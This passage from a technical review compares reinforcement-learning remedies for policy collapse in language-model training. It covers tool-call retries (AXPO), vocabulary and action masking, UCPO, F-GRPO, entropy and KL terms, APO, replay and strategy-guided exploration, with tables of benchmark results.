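Agent Explorative Policy Optimization (AXPO) retries the tool call when all the tool-using rollouts for a question have failed. The trainer keeps the model's reasoning from one of those rollouts, up to the start of the call. The model then writes four new calls and continues from each. The trainer prioritizes rollouts in which the model was least confident about the wording of its call, and the retries add at most 25% to the number of rollouts.

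Fixing the start guarantees that every retry uses a tool. If a fraction $q$ of ordinary rollouts use a tool and a fraction $p_{\text{tool}}$ of those succeed, the chance of at least one successful tool call in $N$ fresh rollouts is

$$1-(1-q\,p_{\text{tool}})^N$$

The probability that at least one of $N$ retries from a fixed start succeeds is $1-(1-p)^N$, where $p$ is the success rate of each retry. A fresh rollout must first call the tool, which happens with probability $q$, and then succeed, which happens with probability $p_{\text{tool}}$. With $q = 0.3$ and both success rates at 0.2, four fresh rollouts produce a successful tool call 22% of the time and four retries 59% of the time. However, the trainer retries only after failures, so $p$ is probably lower than average. Retries do better only if $p$ is above $q\,p_{\text{tool}}$, which is 0.06 here. In training, retries produced a success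 in about 12% of the failed sets at each step.

The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks, in per cent, for Qwen3-VL-Thinking models. Both methods started from the same model, which had first learned from worked examples.

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, AXPO | Pass@4, GRPO | Pass@4, AXPO | Tool use, GRPO | Tool use, AXPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 50.7 | 51.8 | 66.8 | 69.6 | 70.7 | 81.9 |
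| 4B | 58.8 | 60.2 | 71.7 | 74.1 | 64.6 | 86.9 |
| 8B | 60.5 | 62.3 | 74.0 | 75.8 | 69.0 | 82.9 |

AXPO raised pass@4 at least as much as pass@1 at every size, so it did not buy single-attempt accuracy at the expense of coverage.

More tool use does not necessarily make a policy more varied, because training that forces a neglected action may lead the policy to neglect the alternative. On six of the nine benchmarks, the 4B model trained with AXPO called a tool in every rollout. On DynaMath, a set of mathematics problems, its tool use was 96%, compared with 28% with GRPO, but its accuracy was slightly lower (76.4% against 77.2%). The way AXPO assigns credit may encourage this. If any of the four retries succeeds, the reasoning that led to the tool call counts as a success. A failed rollout without a tool is not retried, so the method can favour tool calls even where they are no more accurate.

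Kang and colleagues also tested several ways of spending the extra rollouts, using the 8B model and four of the benchmarks:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.9 | 68.3 |
| GRPO with twice as many rollouts | 52.4 | 68.2 |
| Fresh rollouts instead of retries | 52.1 | 69.1 |
| Retries from randomly chosen failures | 51.0 | 65.8 |
| AXPO | 53.9 | 70.2 |

Retrying random failures again did worse than not intervening. One proposed reason is that in many failed rollouts the model has already committed to one wrong call, so retrying them changes little. That would explain why the retries didn't help, but not why the score fell below GRPO's. The 0.9-point deficit in pass@1 may be noise, since repeated evaluations of the same 8B model typically varied by about one point on each benchmark, and training runs vary too.

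The experiment randomized only which failure to retry. The model always had its full set of tools, so the experiment offers little evidence about random masks. It does support the narrower point that the benefit of extra exploration depends on where the trainer applies it, since doubling the number of ordinary rollouts gained only half a point.

AXPO may also have helped the model use a tool that was absent from training. Kang and colleagues added an image search at test time, simulated by GPT-5.4, and measured accuracy on MMSearch, a set of questions that require looking things up. Pass@1 rose by 4.6 points for the AXPO model and 2.8 for the GRPO model. The difference is small and comes from one benchmark, but it is consistent with the idea that practising varied tool calls makes a model more adaptable.

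### Random masks over the vocabulary

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) found in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* that randomly masking single tokens can change what a model writes about, even though the model can often use synonyms instead. They used GRPO to train pairs of models, in which a proposer writes mathematics problems and a solver answers them. The proposer gets the highest reward when about half of the solver's attempts agree on an answer, which is meant to select problems of the right difficulty. But the proposer soon settles on a few types of question, and the solver learns little from them.

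The trainer draws a new mask for every batch, which keeps each token with probability $\alpha$ and blocks the rest. Tokens needed for formatting are never blocked. The mask affects only what the proposer writes, and the update uses the probabilities over the full vocabulary.

This mismatch changes what the proposer learns. Suppose its usual word has a probability of 0.97 and the mask forces it to write a substitute that has 0.01. If the rollout beats its group's average, the update raises the substitute's logit in proportion to 0.99 and lowers the usual word's in proportion to 0.97. If the update included the mask, the usual word's logit would not change. Leaving the mask out therefore makes the substitute's probability relative to the usual word rise faster after an above-average rollout and fall faster after a below-average one.

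Dineen and colleagues applied the masks while the proposer trained, while it wrote problems for the solver, or at both stages. The table shows the results with $\alpha = 0.75$, after five rounds in which the proposer and the solver took turns training. Diversity is the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of question the proposer wrote over all five rounds. Accuracy is the solver's average on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

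| When the mask applied | Diversity, 4B | Diversity, 8B | Solver accuracy, 4B | Solver accuracy, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.1 | 42.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| Training the proposer | 55.7 | 46.1 | 37.4 | 41.8 |
| Writing the problems | 64.3 | 55.5 | 37.8 | 42.2 |
| Both | 70.2 | 57.2 | 36.5 | 43.8 |

The proposers in the second row trained under masks but wrote their problems without them. Their diversity was 3.6 and 3.9 points higher than without any masks, compared with 18.1 and 15.0 points higher when the masks applied throughout. Training under random masks did change the policy, but most of the gain in diversity depended on keeping the masks in place.

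Masking added variety to the problems themselves as well as their wording. One 8B proposer trained without masks wrote a problem about how many batches Sarah needs to bake 60 cookies on five trays. A proposer trained with masks also wrote about Sarah baking, but its problem involved three kinds of biscuit and required two fractions. Masked proposers made more mistakes, and 32% of the 8B proposer's answers to its own problems were correct at the end, compared with 38% without masks. But they also wrote more problems of suitable difficulty, so the solver still received about twice as many usable problems with correct answers (325 compared with 163).

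At this masking strength, accuracy improved only for the larger model. With a lighter mask ($\alpha = 0.85$), the 4B solver scored 39.3%, one point above the unmasked baseline. The 8B solver gained 4.4 points on average, but that average gives a 30-question competition as much weight as a 1,319-question test. Weighting every question equally reduces the gain to 2.2 points. On MATH-500, the 8B solver did slightly worse than without masks.

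Two further tests suggest that the gain is not just an artefact of the solver's training loop. Dineen and colleagues had GPT-5-mini check the 8B proposers' problems. A fresh 4B model trained only on problems with confirmed answers averaged 41.3% with the masked proposer's problems and 38.2% with the unmasked proposer's. The 8B solver from the masked run also did better than its unmasked counterpart on three of four tests outside mathematics, scoring 55.0% against 44.8% on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, but it did 4.5 points worse on the fourth.

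These results concern masks on the model that writes the training problems. A smaller experiment in the same paper is more relevant to policy collapse in general. Dineen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with ordinary GRPO on the GSM8K school word problems, with and without a mask that blocked 5% of tokens. Entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.10 within 100 steps without the mask. Final entropy was 3.8 times as high when the mask was used.

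The masked model's higher entropy did not bring higher average accuracy. It did better than the unmasked model on four of seven benchmarks, but averaged 37.8% against 38.3%. On MATH-500, whose many questions make chance differences smaller, the masked model scored 63.0% and the unmasked one 70.6%. The higher entropy may also overstate the change in the policy, because blocked words lead the model into unusual phrasing, where its next word is naturally less certain.

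This experiment isolates the effect of a random mask compared with none, though with only one run per setting. It did not test a directed mask, so it does not show whether random masks are better or worse than directed ones. It also did not report pass@k or count solution methods, so it is unclear whether the model kept more ways of solving a problem or only more ways of phrasing a solution.

### Actions that a network rates as useless

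Directed masks can be worse than random ones if they are chosen badly. In a simulated task, a small network trained with PPO had to make a robot arm press a button by choosing one of 64 values for each of four dimensions of movement. In the masked runs, a quarter of the values in each dimension were removed at every step, either at random or because a second network rated them least useful. The arm succeeded in 94% of attempts with random masks, 86% with no masks and 63% with masks chosen by the second network, averaged over three training runs each.

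Both masks removed the same number of actions, so the comparison isolates the choice of actions well. The second network's ratings were poor, agreeing only weakly with the policy's own preferences, so the learned mask probably removed useful values as well as useless ones. The learned mask also lowered the policy's entropy more than the other two conditions. A mask that follows mistaken ratings can remove the same useful value repeatedly, whereas a random mask usually restores it at the next step.

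The advantage of random masks over no masks is doubtful. Another three runs with random masks of the same size averaged 81%, below the 86% without masks. Three other tasks were too easy or too hard to show a difference, with all versions almost always succeeding or almost always failing. Random masks left entropy nearly unchanged, so if they did help, they probably did so as regularisation, by keeping the network from relying too much on particular values, rather than by widening its exploration.

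The learned mask failed where the directed choices in Hu and colleagues' experiment succeeded, probably because its trainer had less reliable information. Counting which tools appeared in six rollouts requires no estimate, and a chess engine judges moves much more reliably than a small model does. The robot's second network had to learn the value of 256 options while the policy was still changing. Random masks may therefore be safer when a trainer has no reliable way to tell which actions are worth trying again.

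## How does masking compare with other remedies?

Remedies can interrupt the feedback loop at several points. Some change how much each sampled answer counts in the update, some keep the policy close to its earlier behaviour, and others change what the policy samples. Several raise pass@k on mathematics, where random action masking does not apply. But most of these remedies do little to bring back an answer that the policy has stopped producing, whereas a mask can force the policy to try it. No study appears to have compared random action masking directly with any of these methods.

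### More weight for rare correct answers

Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO) changes the step in which the likeliest correct answer gets the largest push. Lochab and colleagues add a penalty for dividing probability unevenly among correct answers:

$$L = \log Z - \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(u \,\|\, q)$$

Here $Z$ is the total probability of the correct outputs, $q$ is how the policy divides that probability among them, $u$ is an equal division, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. For any positive $\tau$, only the uniform policy maximises this objective.

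A trainer cannot list all the correct outputs, so in practice UCPO reweights the ones it has sampled. If $n$ rollouts in a group are correct and each has the ordinary advantage $A^+$, rollout $i$ gets

$$A_i = n A^+ w_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1-\tau}{n} + \tau\,\frac{1/\pi(y_i)}{\sum_j 1/\pi(y_j)}$$

The weights add up to 1, so the total advantage of the correct answers stays the same, but improbable answers get a larger share of it. In the earlier worked example, four correct rollouts used algebra, two used a drawing and none listed all the cases. With $\tau = 0.5$, each algebra rollout's advantage falls from 0.577 to 0.481 and each drawing rollout's rises to 0.770. The drawing's probability then rises from 0.200 to 0.216, compared with 0.205 under GRPO. The probability of listing cases still falls, from 0.100 to 0.093, because no rollout used it.

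UCPO's update is weaker than the theorem suggests. Advantages in a group still sum to zero, so in a softmax table with exact weights, UCPO multiplies the average drift between two correct answers by $1-\tau$. The more probable answer's lead grows more slowly but does not shrink. Like GRPO, UCPO does nothing when every rollout in a group is correct, however unevenly the rollouts are spread across the correct answers. The weights depend on the probability of the whole text, so they favour unusual wording as well as unusual methods.

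Lochab and colleagues compared UCPO with several alternatives on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@64 in per cent. The first two models are versions of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model.

| Training | Distilled 1.5B | Distilled 7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.8 / 74.8 | 47.4 / 79.7 | 34.1 / 68.4 |
| UCPO | 39.7 / 78.3 | 47.6 / 83.3 | 33.9 / 73.2 |
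| F-GRPO | 39.1 / 77.4 | 46.7 / 81.2 | 31.8 / 71.6 |
| Entropy bonus | 41.6 / 75.0 | 48.0 / 81.7 | 31.4 / 69.0 |
| Entropy term in the advantage | 40.1 / 75.5 | 46.4 / 83.1 | 32.1 / 72.4 |

UCPO had the highest pass@64 on all three models, 3.5 to 4.8 points above GRPO, although the smallest model lost two points of pass@1. The paper's abstract highlights a gain of 10 points on AIME 2024, but the gain for Qwen2.5-7B was 13.3. These gains amount to three and four extra problems on a 30-question exam, and the entropy term in the advantage produced gains at least as large in both cases. UCPO also raised equation diversity among correct answers from 0.182 to 0.215. It needs no extra rollouts and takes about as much compute to train as GRPO.

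### Less weight for easy problems

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, shrink the updates on problems that the model mostly solves. If $X$ of the $N$ rollouts in a group are correct, they multiply every advantage by

$$\left(1 - \frac{X}{N}\right)^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, their usual choice, and eight rollouts, the factor is 0.94 when one rollout is correct, 0.71 when four are and 0.35 when seven are. BBG applies the same principle more strictly, skipping a problem once half of its rollouts are correct.

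Their argument starts from group size. Suppose all correct answers together have probability $\mu$, and one rare correct method has probability $\rho$. The chance that a group produces an update without containing the rare method is

$$(1-\rho)^N - (\mu-\rho)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

The first term is the chance that the rare method is missing from the group, and the other two remove the groups that are entirely right or entirely wrong. With $\mu = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.05$, the result is 30% for groups of two, 56% for groups of eight and 19% for groups of 32. Very small groups often give no signal, and large ones usually contain the rare method, so the most dangerous groups are medium-sized ones, including the commonly used size of eight.

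Training runs with Qwen2.5-7B roughly followed this pattern. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

| Training | Group size | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| GRPO | 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| GRPO | 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| GRPO | 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 |
| F-GRPO | 8 | 38.6 | 70.3 |
| GRPO, lower learning rate | 8 | 37.8 | 69.2 |
| GRPO, entropy bonus | 8 | 37.8 | 69.5 |
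| GRPO, KL penalty | 8 | 37.2 | 72.0 |
| Differential smoothing | 8 | 37.7 | 73.8 |

F-GRPO matched the coverage that GRPO reached with four times as many rollouts, without using extra compute. But lowering GRPO's learning rate to match the average size of F-GRPO's updates achieved 5.1 points of the 6.2-point gain in coverage. Most of the gain could therefore come from changing the policy less. A KL penalty and differential smoothing, which adjusts updates using the probability of each answer, gave better coverage than F-GRPO but lower pass@1.

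The same weighting raised pass@256 in all nine combinations of three models and three training methods, by 3.9 points on average, and never lowered average pass@1 on mathematics. In Lochab and colleagues' runs, F-GRPO also raised coverage on every model, but it lowered pass@1 by 0.7 to 2.7 points. Part of the difference may be because Plyusov and colleagues tried three values of $\gamma$ in each setting and chose checkpoints by their accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks.

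Plyusov and colleagues also found more direct evidence that F-GRPO protects rare solutions. For each problem, they took five correct solutions that the base model rarely wrote. The F-GRPO model gave these solutions a higher total probability than the GRPO model did on 89 of 97 problems.

### Falling coverage with only one right answer

Plyusov and colleagues also trained a small network, with about 3 million parameters, to solve mazes. Only one sequence of moves, the shortest path, counted as correct for each maze. Under GRPO, pass@k at large $k$ often dropped early in training and recovered later, and F-GRPO reduced the drop. With groups of 128, the final GRPO policy solved 75.8% of unseen mazes in one attempt and 76.9% in 256 attempts, compared with 93.6% and 96.5% for the F-GRPO policy.

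Each maze had only one correct answer, so the early drop must have come from the policy becoming less likely to find that answer on some mazes, rather than from losing alternative correct answers. GRPO's final scores for one attempt and for 256 are almost equal, so the policy solved most mazes either nearly always or nearly never. It had settled on wrong routes in about 23% of the mazes.

Pass@k therefore measures how many problems a policy can still solve, not how many ways it can solve each one. If a policy solves each of two problems 5% of the time, its pass@256 is nearly 100%. If training then raises one success rate to 99% and cuts the other to 0.01%, pass@256 falls to 51%, even when each problem has only one right answer. Pass@k can also miss a loss of variety, because a policy that gives the same correct answer every time has a perfect score at every $k$. To find out whether correct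 answers have become less varied, researchers have to compare the answers directly.

### Entropy bonuses and clipping

An entropy bonus adds $\lambda H(\pi)$ to the objective, so the policy gains by staying uncertain. If the policy can be any distribution over complete outputs, the optimum is

$$\pi(y) \propto e^{R(y)/\lambda}$$

where $R(y)$ is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. All correct outputs get equal probability, which is what UCPO aims for. Lochab and colleagues state a theorem in which wrong outputs get none when $\lambda$ is small, but that is not quite right. Under the formula, each wrong output keeps $e^{-1/\lambda}$ times the probability of a correct one. At $\lambda = 0.1$ this is only 0.0045%. However, with 100,000 wrong outputs for every correct one, the policy would be right just 18% of the time, and a language model has far more ways than that to be wrong. A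 KL penalty is safer because it counts each wrong output only as much as the base model does.

The right strength for an entropy bonus also depends on the data. In *Magistral* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model, entropy still fell with a bonus when the data were all mathematics. When the developers added code, the same coefficient made entropy rise far too much. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) instead adds a capped entropy term to the advantage. The optimiser treats this term as a constant, so the term strengthens the tokens that the model chose when it was uncertain, without directly rewarding uncertainty. The term shrinks as the model becomes confident. In Lochab and colleagues' comparison, this method raised pass@64 on all three models but lowered pass@1 by one to two points.

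*Magistral* reports better behaviour from a higher upper clipping limit. At the usual limit of 0.2, the objective doesn't reward raising a token's probability from 1% to above 1.2% in one batch, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 0.28, which moves the rare token's threshold to 1.28%. The change needs no extra computation, but its results vary. In Plyusov and colleagues' runs, DAPO had higher pass@256 than GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B (69.3% against 64.1%) and lower on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (54.2% against 59.9%). *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) reports that the higher limit was harmful in all four of its agent environments.

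Both remedies act on tokens, and the choice of strategy makes up very little of a model's token entropy. If each answer $Y$ uses one strategy $S$, then

$$H(Y) = H(S) + H(Y \mid S)$$

Suppose a model picks one of two methods with equal probability and then writes 500 tokens, each with 0.3 bits of entropy. The choice of method contributes 1 bit and the wording contributes 150. If the model abandons one method completely, the average entropy per token falls from 0.302 to 0.300 bits, too small a change to notice on a training plot. An entropy bonus rewards each bit of entropy equally, whether it comes from the wording or the method, and an answer offers far more places to vary the wording.

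Experiments support this. In Lochab and colleagues' test, adding the entropy bonus to GRPO lowered equation diversity among correct answers from 0.182 to 0.154. *DyJR* (2026), which proposes a replay method, found no benefit in accuracy either. Accuracy averaged 29.7% with a token-level bonus and 29.8% without.

### KL penalties and anchors

In Plyusov and colleagues' comparison, a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 raised pass@256 by 7.9 points and left pass@1 almost unchanged. The penalty did worse in *Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), where it lowered pass@1 by three to five points on the three models tested and improved coverage on only two. A difference in the strength of the penalty could explain much of the gap between these results. The penalty also adds computation, since the trainer has to run the reference model on every rollout.

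Wang and colleagues object that the penalty discourages confidence even when the answer is right. Their method, Anchored Policy Optimization (APO), changes only what happens after a mistake. When an update lowers the probability of a wrong token, most of the freed probability goes to tokens that are already likely. For example, if the wrong token has a probability of 0.5 and two alternatives have 0.4 and 0.1, a gradient step of size 1 raises the alternatives' logits by 0.4 and 0.1. The ratio between their probabilities then grows from 4 to 5.4. Such logit changes cancelled within each group in the softmax table, but they do not cancel at a point in the text that only one rollout reaches.

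For tokens in wrong answers, APO replaces the usual probability ratio with

$$\lambda\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)} \;-\; \frac{\beta}{Z_{\text{ref}}}\sum_{k \in S}\pi_\theta(k)$$

$S$ contains the reference model's eight most likely tokens at that point, excluding the wrong token, and $Z_{\text{ref}}$ is their total probability under the reference model. $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are fixed at 1.05 and 0.1. Because the advantage is negative, the optimiser updates the model to reduce this expression, which lowers the probability of the wrong token and raises the probabilities of the tokens in $S$.

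The table gives pass@1 and coverage in per cent, averaged over five benchmarks. Coverage means pass@256 on the three small benchmarks and pass@16 on the two larger ones.

| Model | Base | GRPO | GRPO with KL penalty | APO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4 / 71.9 | 42.7 / 70.6 | 37.8 / 72.9 | 43.6 / 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.7 / 77.0 | 48.7 / 76.6 | 44.5 / 75.1 | 50.7 / 78.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 18.8 / 55.1 | 25.1 / 43.8 | 22.0 / 47.0 | 25.5 / 47.1 |

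APO did better than GRPO on both measures for every model. Only the Llama model lost much coverage under GRPO, and APO recovered 3.3 of the 11.3 lost points. Applying a KL penalty only to wrong answers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a pass@1 of 46.8%, below plain GRPO, so intervening only on wrong answers does not fully explain APO's benefit.

However, its push on each token in $S$ is proportional to the token's current probability. A token whose probability has fallen close to zero therefore gets almost no push, even if it was likely under the reference model.

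### Replaying earlier answers

A trainer can also store good answers and train on them later, even if the policy no longer produces them. Li and colleagues do this in Targeted Adaptive Replay (TAR). Before training, they sample 128 answers per problem from the base model and keep up to three different correct ones. During training, TAR raises the probability of a stored answer only if it has become less likely than under the base model, and it concentrates on the tokens that have lost the most probability.

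TAR raised the 1.5B model's pass@1 from GRPO's 37.9% to 41.2% and its pass@8 from 60.2% to 61.1%. It also restored about 40% of the equation diversity that GRPO had removed. The 0.5B model's pass@1 hardly changed, but its pass@8 rose by 1.5 points. Constantly replaying the stored answers preserved about as much diversity in the 1.5B model, but pass@1 was only 37.6%, so it matters that TAR does not alter healthy answers.

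TAR's main drawback is the sampling it requires before training. For 7,500 problems, 128 answers each makes 960,000, whereas three epochs of GRPO with groups of eight use 180,000 rollouts. Generating an answer takes less compute than training on it, but this is still a large addition. TAR also cannot restore a method that the base model did not use in those 128 attempts.

*DyJR* describes a scheme that uses fewer resources. It stores the policy's recent successful answers and deletes them after eight training steps. A Jensen–Shannon penalty discourages the policy from moving away from these answers. Each step adds 512 stored answers to 4,096 new rollouts. Over three runs each, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 34.1% on six mathematics benchmarks with this method and 29.8% with GRPO. Keeping answers for 64 steps instead of eight lowered the score to 30.9%.

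A language model also sorted 16 answers to each of 50 problems by strategy. The base model used at least two strategies on 78% of the problems, the GRPO model on 12% and the DyJR model on 58%. Coherent but wrong strategies counted too, so GRPO's decline may partly reflect the model dropping wrong strategies. A second test started from a model that had learned five ways of writing database queries and gave it 32 attempts at each question. After GRPO, the model used only one of the five ways on 95% of questions, while after DyJR it used at least two on 89%. The mathematics runs all used the higher upper clipping limit of 0.28, which was not enough to keep GRPO's strategies varied.

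TAR and DyJR differ in how they treat a nearly lost answer. Let $u$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability under the model that wrote the stored answer. TAR weights the token by $1-u$, so the pull is strongest when the token has almost vanished. Differentiating DyJR's penalty gives a pull of

$$u \ln\frac{1+u}{2u}$$

which is greatest when $u$ is about 0.3 and falls to a sixth of that when $u$ is 0.01. TAR can therefore revive an old answer, while DyJR mainly stops recent ones from disappearing.

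### Stating a strategy first

Strategy-Guided Exploration (SGE), by Szot and colleagues, changes how actions are sampled. The agent writes a short strategy before each action. The trainer samples the strategy at a high temperature and the action at a lower one, because random variation in an action often makes no difference to the outcome. In one phone task, an agent had to open a menu to change a file's extension from .md to .txt. With ordinary sampling, the agent tapped slightly different points on the filename, while with SGE it tapped several parts of the dialogue box and hit the menu in one sample.

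On some rollouts, SGE also shows the model a strategy that failed on the same task and asks for a new one that avoids its flaws. This is similar to how Zhang and colleagues delete chess moves the model has already tried, but it doesn't require a list of possible strategies in advance. However, the model may not follow the request, just as it may not keep to a list of allowed moves.

The table shows single-attempt success on tasks that were not in the training set, in per cent, averaged over three runs for the trained models:

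| Environment | Before training | GRPO | SGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 13.5 | 22.0 | 29.2 |
| Phone apps | 16.7 | 21.9 | 36.7 |
| Household tasks | 42.6 | 46.0 | 60.8 |
| Tool use | 47.8 | 49.3 | 66.6 |

The GRPO agents also wrote a strategy before acting, so the difference comes from the mixed temperatures and the reflection on earlier attempts. The untrained model solved 69% of the hard coding problems used for training at least once in 2,048 attempts. SGE solved 73% in a single attempt, and no other training method got above 64%. SGE must therefore have solved some problems that the untrained model missed in all 2,048 independent attempts. Feedback from earlier failures, which independent attempts lack, probably helped.

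An agent trained with SGE has to write a strategy before every action, which slows it down in use. The method also needs a capable model to start with. In a test on especially hard coding problems, it helped models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, but one with 600 million stayed close to 0%.

### Asking some rollouts to fail

*RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) varies the rollouts in a group by prompting for different rewards. It first fine-tunes a model on successful and failed tool-use conversations, each labeled in the prompt as high or low reward. During GRPO, each rollout in a group gets a random label, so the group is likely to contain both successes and failures. At test time, the prompt always carries the high-reward label.

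Zhong and colleagues tested this on multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool use. When GRPO started from the same fine-tuned model, adding random labels raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 73.75% to 85% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 46.25% to 48.75%. The reported percentages imply a test of 80 tasks, so Qwen gained nine tasks and Llama two. Most of Qwen's improvement over ordinary imitation followed by GRPO, which scored 48.75%, came from the first stage. Random labels after ordinary imitation did not help either model.

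RC-GRPO addresses zero-advantage groups more than it addresses narrowing. Suppose four rollouts with the high label all succeed and four with the low label all fail. Their advantages are +1 and −1 respectively, even though the model may have already mastered the task. The group produces an update, but the update doesn't favour a second successful method over the usual one. Comparing rollouts with different labels also adds noise, for the same reason that rollouts in one group should share a mask.

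### Masking beside the alternatives

Masking is most useful when a policy chooses from a short list and has almost stopped trying some of the options. Reweighting has few or no samples of those options to reweight, and replay needs an earlier success to store. When the policy generates free text, there is no list of options to mask, and TAR or SGE are more promising ways to recover a neglected approach.

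In the table, "revive" means to directly raise the probability of an option that is missing from current rollouts. The fourth column shows whether the method's effect remains when the trained model runs without the intervention.

| Method | Needs a list of actions? | Can it revive a missing option? | Does it change the policy at test time? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCPO | No | No | Yes | Better coverage on three models in mathematics |
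| F-GRPO | No | No | Yes | Better coverage in nine comparisons, but a lower learning rate gave most of the gain in one of them |
| Entropy bonus | No | Weakly, and it also favours wrong options | Yes | Mixed, with less varied equations in one test |
| Higher clipping limit | No | No | Yes | Mixed |
| KL penalty | No | Weakly | Yes | Mixed |
| APO | No | Weakly | Yes | Better accuracy and coverage than GRPO on three models |
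| TAR | No | Yes, if the base model's stored answers include it | Yes | Two small models in mathematics |
| DyJR | No | Weakly, and only recent successes | Yes | Repeated runs in mathematics, single runs in coding and database queries |
| SGE | No | Yes, if the model can think of it | Yes, and the agent still writes strategies | Four agent environments, three runs each |
| RC-GRPO | No | No | Yes, and the prompt still needs a label | Two models on 80 tool-use tasks |
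| Random masking | Yes | Yes | Unclear for choices from the full list | The Conductor, without a matched control |
| Directed masking | Yes | Yes | Probably | Better than GRPO on chess puzzles, without a random control |
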